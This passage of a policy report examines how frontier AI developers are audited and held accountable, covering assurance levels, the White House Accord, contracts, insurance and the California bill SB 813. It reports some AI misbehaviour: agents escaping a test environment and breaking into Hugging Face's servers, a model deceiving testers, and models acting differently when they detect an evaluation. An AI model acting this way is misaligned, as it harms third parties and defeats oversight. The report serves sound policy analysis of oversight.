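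In one respect, though, an AI model is easier to recheck than a factory. The smoke an auditor measured in Gujarat was gone when the engineers arrived, typically ten days later, so some of the difference between their readings was due to chance. A developer can store an exact copy of the model an auditor tested, and another team can repeat the tests on it months later. A legislature would only have to require developers to keep the copies and provide access to them.

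Measurement is a more serious obstacle. The rechecks in Gujarat worked because two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get about the same number, so a large gap pointed to a bad auditor. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon have no such agreed number. Brundage and colleagues describe the difficulty in penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. If they get in easily, the defenses are weak, but if they fail, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. An auditor who reports that a model's safeguards held could therefore be right, unlucky or lazy, and a formula like Gujarat's, which paid auditors for accuracy, would have no reliable result to compare the report with.

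One possible way around this is a theoretical proposal, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A licensing body could test AI auditors this way by giving them models in which it had planted hidden flaws. An auditor that kept missing the flaws would lose its license, even if no accident had exposed its work. The method would test only for the kinds of flaw that the licensing body could think of and build, so the body would need its own skilled staff.

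The hardest difference to deal with is that the worst harms from AI might come without smaller accidents first. Airlines and nuclear operators have become safer partly by studying near misses, and inspectors investigated PIP after its implants ruptured. AI has already produced smaller incidents that investigators can learn from, such as the attack involving Hugging Face that METR examined, so there may be some warning signs. Such incidents would help less with a danger that appeared only when a model crossed some threshold of ability, or when a criminal group first tried to use it for a biological attack.

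Credit ratings are the closest precedent for this kind of failure. Rising house prices hid the rating agencies' mistakes for years, and a regulator that judged the agencies by their results would have seen little wrong. When house prices fell, the mistakes came to light across thousands of securities at once. Frontier developers use similar methods and may hire the same few auditors, so an error in a widely used safety test could also affect several companies at once.

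## What do today's voluntary standards and outside audits of AI developers check?

As of December 2026, outsiders mostly check how a frontier developer's particular models behave in tests and whether its management procedures are in order. They see much less of how the company trains its models, uses them internally, or decides that a model is safe enough to release. Developers still choose which outsiders to admit and on what terms, although in 2026 several promised more access.

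### Who checks what

The leading developers have safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. A framework typically names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply once a model comes close to having those abilities. The company runs most of the tests, and its executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders can compare what the company publishes with what it promised, but they usually cannot repeat the tests.

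The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, helps its members compare methods and share information about threats. It does not police whether they follow their own frameworks.

Specialist evaluators come closer to real checking. METR, an American nonprofit, is best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, studies whether models deceive their users or testers. In May 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it had deceived testers so often. Anthropic published that advice when it released the model, and said it had largely fixed the problem in the released version. Apollo's test was useful, but Apollo could not have blocked the release, and Anthropic judged for itself whether the fix was good enough.

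Consulting firms also test AI systems for their clients. Some of today's evaluation methods grew out of efforts to advertise new models, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). The head of AI at Booz Allen, one of these consulting firms, told Curi that many evaluations still focus on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes.

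Among published standards, ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management system, and AIUC-1, from the insurance startup AIUC, covers AI agents. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the American accountants' professional body now offers AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, a common examination of how a company protects data, and the agents undergo new tests every quarter. This may help a business choose an agent, but the business would learn little about how the developer trained the underlying model or protects it from theft.

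### What outside evaluators cannot see

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that a proper audit of a frontier developer would require deep, secure access to confidential information. They found that current practice falls short in several ways.

Limited access is the most basic problem. Most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. Developers that offer more access negotiate each contract individually, and the public rarely sees the terms. These developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of a favorable report therefore cannot tell whether the developer withheld an unfavorable one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and examine models' inner workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of safety decisions. Access to the most sensitive material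 could be limited to a few members of the audit team, who would read it on the developer's premises.

They expect confidential information to become more important. Developers may keep some dangerous models for internal use, where no customer can test them, and may publish less about their safeguards so that criminals cannot learn how to break them.

Most assessments are also too narrow, because in a badly run company, a model that passes every test can still be stolen or cause harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's released products could easily have missed the weakness in its testing environment. Brundage and colleagues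 would have auditors examine the whole organization for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

One set of recommendations for protecting auditors' independence includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms in either direction. It also calls for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors' pay deserves priority, because many pollution auditors there filed false reports even though they already had qualifications and limited terms.

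A single test before release goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change fastest most often. Auditors would periodically study safety culture and management in depth, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor a model's behavior continuously.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The levels describe how much an auditor has to take on trust, not how safe the developer is.

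| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the developer | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the developer's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
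| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the developer has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop a model from helping with biological weapons. At the lowest level, an auditor might attack the model the developer supplies and report that the safeguards held, while trusting that customers receive the same model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the developer's own test records and ask its staff about attacks that succeeded. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to verify that the developer had not swapped the model or hidden the records.

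No auditor can yet do that for a frontier developer. The makers of the PIP breast implants deceived their certifier by hiding evidence before each visit, and today's AI audits would be vulnerable to similar fraud. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on the higher levels and start trying them out.

### Private auditors under public rules

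Brundage and colleagues want private firms and nonprofits to carry out the audits, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. But they also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation, and government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards.

They do not present audits as a replacement for regulation. Auditors need meaningful standards to judge a company against, and the company needs strong reasons to meet them. If only the careful developers pay for audits, their rivals avoid the expense and the public stays exposed to the least careful company.

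Some contributors have a stake in the proposal, including employees of METR, Apollo, AIUC and UL's commercial arm, all of which could gain from a larger market for AI assessment. Ball is also a contributor, though contributors did not have to agree with every claim. The proposal covers only closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. An auditor cannot monitor every copy of a model that anyone can download.

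### What changed during 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in METR, which carried out an unusually thorough outside investigation and published its report in late August. METR examined a failure during OpenAI's own testing. Examining such a failure is much closer to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind than testing a finished product.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, partly to verify that companies that had promised to slow development were doing so. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would be able to see roughly as much as its internal risk staff can, and would be free to publish what they found. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not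 remove a finding because it was unfavorable.

This would fill much of the gap in access, but critics have focused on the auditors' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. But he also thinks auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticize them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects commercial and political interests to decide what gets removed. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

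The exception for proprietary information is the easiest to abuse, because almost everything a frontier developer knows about training a model is proprietary. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides could settle disputes over what to remove, so that the company would not make the final decision.

OpenAI published a voluntary plan for reporting incidents that same month, after identifying six new ones. Outside auditors would take part in the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts are good but depend only on the companies' "goodwill". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled the body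 on FINRA.

Testing has also become harder. In August, the nonprofit Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently on the same tasks when only the user's apparent identity changes. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Newer ones do not, which makes the behavior harder for evaluators to spot.

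An AI auditor may have to make the whole test look like ordinary use, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test, even one that is unannounced like a surprise factory inspection. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behavior when it does not appear to detect testing. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that having people review a random sample of conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. He told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

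### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the December announcements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

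1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
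4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

The accord initially had no deadlines. In December the companies met with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, and agreed to the dates below, which Stan lists from a White House statement.

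| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

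The accord's controls apply during training as well as after release, which makes it broader in that respect than most earlier outside testing. An auditor who assessed these controls properly would look at risks inside the company. If such an audit had taken place in early 2026, the auditors might have examined the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from.

But the deadlines are in an awkward order, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place. The company will write those standards itself, so an auditor could confirm that it meets a weak standard. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends them to a public agency.

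The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement came with no enforcement mechanism. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That may deter companies that want federal contracts and favorable policy, but only if the president cares whether they comply.

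Opinions differ on whether the accord is a first step or the whole policy. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it "a start". Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished". Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it in many ways a positive move toward self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

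In December, Microsoft, which is not one of the six signatories, went further than the accord. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for a law requiring government tests of the most advanced models before release, alongside developers' own tests and independent assessments.

### Rules for the auditors

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the accord also doesn't say who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them. It could also agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the biggest risks, and customers might then mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement.

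One developer could pay for a two-week review of its written procedures, while another could let specialists attack its models and question its engineers for six months. Both would have hired an external auditor by December 31. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and an independent check on audit quality.

Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). His firm and Desai's both sell audits, so both have a commercial interest in the rules they ask for. Accreditation requirements would suit established firms and could shut out small research groups that know more about AI. Sullivan is open about the commercial interest, arguing that a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from cheaper rivals.

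The complaint does not depend on their interests, though. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Evidence from credit ratings and pollution audits supports this concern, since raters and auditors grew lenient when companies could choose and pay them.

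An independence rule would be hard to write for a field this small. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, although OpenAI gave METR free access to its models for the Hugging Face investigation. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

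Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Developers and safety officials reply that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are reasonable. Banning such ties, like strictly capping the number of former industry staff, would exclude experts who are already scarce. The shortage is even worse if Chiodo is right that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Disclosure and waiting periods would be more practical.

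### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what a developer's employees may tell an outside evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter on October 8.

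OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the three had committed a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had shared.

The researchers give a different account, Chan reports. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in itself, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced AI monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warns that the dismissals may have discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urges OpenAI to keep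 its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer has good reason to control confidential information, and an invitation to METR did not entitle every employee to share everything. But a company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to discourage candor.

Under either account, OpenAI invited the evaluator, decided what its employees could tell it, and then judged whether they had exceeded those limits. METR did publish a detailed report, so a company's goodwill can produce real scrutiny. But an evaluator that relies on donations instead of developers' fees is still not fully independent, because only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's staff and records. If employees become afraid to speak, the evaluator can lose its best source of information even if its contract stays the same.

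Financial auditors have more protection than AI evaluators, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a company's directors and executives from coercing or misleading its auditor. An AI developer could provide part of this protection by writing down in advance which employees may talk to an evaluator and about what, and by letting someone outside the company decide whether an employee broke the rules. Only a legislature could require every developer to do this.

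### Which functions these arrangements perform

Today's voluntary arrangements partly perform three of an overseer's six functions. They are strongest at obtaining information and checking claims, but even these depend on the developer's consent.

| Function | Performed today? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Partly | Each developer writes its own thresholds. The accord names common risks but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. |
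| Obtaining information | Partly | Evaluators see what developers agree to show them. |
| Verifying claims | Partly | METR, Apollo and others test models and sometimes investigate incidents, at about the level of AAL-1. |
| Stopping an activity | No | An evaluator can advise against a release, but only the developer can halt it. |
| Punishing breaches | Hardly | A certifier can withdraw a certificate. The accord has no penalties, and the class action over the Hugging Face incident that Duball describes relies on a public court. |
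| Answering to the public | Hardly | Some evaluators publish reports, but the public cannot change the rules or replace the people who apply them. |

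## What can contracts and insurance enforce?

A contract can bind developers and their customers without any new law, but it can be enforced only against people who agreed to it. Insurance is also a contract, and the insurer has its own reason to demand care because it loses money when its client causes harm.

### Who can enforce a contract?

Four kinds of contract terms limit what people do with AI models. A developer's usage policy lists what its customers may not do. A model license sets conditions for people who download a model and run it on their own computers. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, have terms of service. A procurement clause is a condition set by a buyer, such as a security test before delivery.

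| Contract term | Who can detect a breach | Who can sue | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer, if it can monitor use | The developer | Closing the account |
| Model license | Almost nobody, unless the misuse becomes public | The developer | Ending the license, a court order or damages |
| Cloud terms | The cloud provider, from account and computing records | The cloud provider | Cutting off service |
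| Procurement clause | The buyer, if it may test or inspect the product | The buyer | Withholding payment, canceling or damages |

Remedies work best when a company can apply them without going to court. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block an abusive customer within minutes, but ending a license does not delete a copy the customer has already downloaded. A cloud provider could stop a reckless developer by cutting off its computing power, but would lose a large customer. It might also damage its own investment, since some cloud providers own stakes in developers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. If the other side disputes the breach, the case goes to a public court or to an arbitrator whose decisions courts enforce.

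The main limit is that people harmed by an AI system have usually not signed any of these contracts. American courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties intended to grant that right, and developers have little reason to grant it. If a customer breaks a usage policy and injures a stranger, the stranger has to rely on tort law. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it was in this position when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

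Customers have contracts, but the terms favor the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that Anthropic's terms are comparable. A business that paid $60,000 over that period and lost $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $60,000. Developers do cover customers against copyright claims. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* recounts that manufacturers of physical products used similar disclaimers until courts threw them out. Software companies still rely on such disclaimers.

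### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over military use of Claude tested whether a private company's terms can restrain a government. The dates below come mainly from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
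| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy bars lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. |
| Fall 2025 | The Pentagon demands permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gives up most of its restrictions but keeps those two. |
| January 9, 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. |
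| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. |
| February 26–27 | Anthropic refuses. President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with it. |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. He uses two different laws. |
| August 27 | Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, strikes down one designation. |
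| September 25 | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upholds the other by two votes to one. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

The request was still pending in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

Anthropic had no way to detect a breach of its policy for military work, which Lin described as "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. An Anthropic executive once asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it did not object to that use, but the Pentagon still cited the inquiry as a reason for distrust.

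Anthropic never sued to enforce its restrictions. It relied on being able to refuse to sell without them, which worked poorly because the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's announcement, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

A government also has powers that other customers lack. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated the company as essential to national security. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the security-risk designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

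Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The law at issue concerned adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The appeals court applied a broader law from 2018. The majority read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product in a way that stopped it working, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but its training shaped what each new version would refuse to do, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deception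 or subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

If the majority's reading stands, a developer that openly limits military use of its models can lose both the contract and its sales to military contractors. The majority also made a democratic argument. According to Stanciuc, it held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks. On surveillance, Anthropic replied that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so "all lawful uses" could permit too much. Congress could settle both points with a statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose and would be written by legislators whom voters can remove.

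### How insurers make clients more careful

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines whether they succeed. Trout works for the insurance startup AIUC, which did not fund the research.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer against theft of its model. It can use several tools to limit the risk:

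- A deductible leaves the developer to pay the first part of any loss.
- A lower premium rewards it for keeping the model on isolated computers.
- Inspections check that the computers really are isolated.
- An exclusion removes cover for some losses, such as those caused by ignoring known security holes.
- The insurer can refuse a claim if the developer broke the policy's conditions.

Insurers can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers, for example, funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

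Trout's test is whether these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. The answer depends first on how badly companies would behave without insurance. If a product hurts its own buyers, they may stop buying it, so the market already encourages some care. Trout sees more room for insurers to help with rare catastrophes that harm people other than a product's buyers. Frontier developers may neglect these risks because they are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits competitors, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

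The insurer must have the means and the motive to inspect developers. Trout prefers a single specialized insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would not risk losing clients to a more lenient competitor, as the rating agencies did. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the developers, who would share one another's losses. Sharing losses would give each developer a reason to want the others inspected properly, but owning the insurer would give the developers control over their own inspector.

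Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive puts no outsider's money at risk, so outsiders have no reason to look closely at the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives.

Trout does not expect the preferred arrangement to appear unless government requires developers to buy catastrophe cover. The requirement would matter because an insurer's refusal to cover an activity stops it only if it cannot go ahead uninsured. In 2012 the United States and its allies blocked most shipments of Iranian oil by cutting tankers off from liability insurance. This worked because nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured ships.

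Insurance also depends on liability law, as Hadfield and Freedman point out. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) made this objection to a draft report for California, which had suggested that insurance alone would make developers pay for the harm they cause others.

### Damages larger than the company

Even a perfectly reliable court cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The average yearly savings would be

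for society: 0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

for the developer: 0.005 × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

The safeguard saves society much more than it costs, but it saves the developer less than it costs. If the possible damage rose to $5 trillion, society would save $25 billion a year, while the developer would still save only $0.25 billion. The developer would gain nothing from a different safeguard that reduced the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

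Compulsory insurance could close the gap. If the developer had to carry $200 billion of cover, an insurer that could verify the safeguard would expect to save 0.005 × $200 billion, or $1 billion a year, and could cut the premium by that amount. The developer would also save $0.25 billion on its own assets, so it would gain $1.25 billion from a safeguard that costs $1 billion. If the insurer could not verify the safeguard, it would charge the same premium with or without it, and the insurance would add no incentive to install it.

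Actual cover is far smaller. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. In this example, that much cover would justify a discount of only $1.5 million. The most valuable developers are worth far more than $50 billion, so they have more to lose, but a pandemic started with a model's help could cost more than any of them could pay.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. If a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would charge the company for that larger risk while it could still pay. The method would not work for catastrophes that happen without smaller accidents first.

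### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data theft is the closest precedent for AI insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) find that cyber insurers did little to reduce their clients' risk.

The insurers had poor data because companies did not have to report most attacks. They judged clients mainly through long questionnaires that missed technical details, such as how a company set up its encryption. Since they could not measure a client's risk, they usually based premiums on its revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. An insurer that asked for a more intrusive assessment risked losing the client to a competitor. Past data also went out of date. A surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many premiums.

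Insurers did not reliably learn from their own claims either. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept details of a client's security out of the record, in case someone used them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that, for many AI risks, insurers will similarly help clients avoid liability without making their systems safer.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard practice. The two accounts are compatible. An insurer can easily ask whether a client uses a well-known safeguard, but frontier AI has few safeguards that experts agree on, and checking them takes rare skills.

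Schwarcz and Wolff see some role for AI insurance. They think insurers could do well with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and fairly frequent. For less visible risks, they want government to make companies report incidents, which would give both insurers and regulators data. They concede that regulators would struggle with many of the same questions as insurers about which safeguards work.

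### Losses that arrive together

Insurers can pay large claims because their clients rarely all make claims in the same year. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. An insurer covering them all would pay an average of $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the yearly total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer can set a premium with confidence.

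Now suppose that all 10,000 clients use the same model and the only danger is a defect in it. The average annual payout is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Even if it collected $130 million a year and kept all of it, it would need more than 75 years to save $10 billion. Adding clients who use the same model would only make the payout larger.

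Unpredictable individual losses add to the difficulty. False content produced by AI has cost companies anywhere from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case over Air Canada's chatbot, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to a fraud that used fake video of its executives.

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering some AI risks. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers that file for an exclusion don't have to use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. CSIS calls the trend regulation "by withdrawal". Exclusions may discourage ordinary businesses from using AI, but they don't specify safeguards that a business could adopt in return for cover.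 They also put little direct pressure on a developer that is willing to go uninsured.

### Insurance with a safety standard

A few specialist insurers are trying to offer that list. AIUC offers each client up to $50 million of cover alongside its AIUC-1 standard. The standard's tests give the insurer information that it would not get from a questionnaire.

In principle, this arrangement improves on an ordinary audit, because an insurer that passes a dangerous product has to pay the claims, whereas an auditor keeps the fee unless someone finds out. That advantage depends on who bears the loss. Armilla, another specialist, arranges policies backed by other insurers' money, and such a firm may care more about selling policies than those insurers would like. An insurer that writes its own standard also has a commercial reason to avoid one that few clients can pass.

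The field's small size creates conflicts of interest here too. According to the biographical notes in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani is a board member of METR, and AIUC chief executive Rune Kvist is a former Anthropic employee.

AIUC's $50 million would also be trivial in a catastrophe, and a developer could train a dangerous model without ever needing an AIUC-1 certificate.

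### The nuclear model

Nuclear power shows how governments have handled a risk too large for private insurers. Before 1957, American insurers made clear that they would not fully cover reactors at any price that electricity companies could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which now works in layers:

1. Each operator buys a required amount of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, up to a fixed amount per reactor.
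3. The law caps the industry's total liability, and Congress decides how to deal with any remaining damage.

The shared fund gives every reactor operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory AI liability insurance modeled on the nuclear system. CSIS agrees that government may have to cover the largest losses, but doubts that government can copy that system directly. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places, and an accident at one causes losses in one area. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses around the world.

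Part of this difficulty depends on whom the law holds responsible. Nuclear law holds the reactor's operator liable, even if a supplier made the faulty part. Trout similarly finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party liable, regardless of fault. A legislature could make the frontier developer that party, and an insurer would then have a handful of clients to inspect instead of thousands. Liability caps in today's contracts instead pass most of the risk to customers.

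A state guarantee creates moral hazard of its own, because developers may take more risks if they expect taxpayers to pay for a catastrophe. The government can charge for the guarantee or require safeguards in return, but either way it needs officials who can judge the risk, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff do for reactors.

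## What roles do new laws and bills give to private verifiers?

California will designate private verifiers, but developers won't have to use them. Illinois requires developers to hire private auditors, who don't need a license. A draft bill in Congress would combine the two approaches. In the European Union, a public office oversees the most capable models directly, and private certifiers mostly check other kinds of AI.

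### SB 813 as a liability shield

As it stood in late March 2025, California's SB 813 was the first serious attempt to turn licensed private regulation of AI into law. Under that version, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would write safety standards, certify AI models and applications that met them, and withdraw certificates from those that no longer did.

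Certification was a complete defense if a model injured someone or damaged property, unless the harm was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee thought companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could later show they had known about them.

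This shield was much wider than the safe harbor Dean Ball proposed the following month, which would cover only harm from other people's misuse. It was also harder to lose, because it depended on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury. Three advocacy groups complained that a developer could keep its protection even after the attorney general began to remove its regulator.

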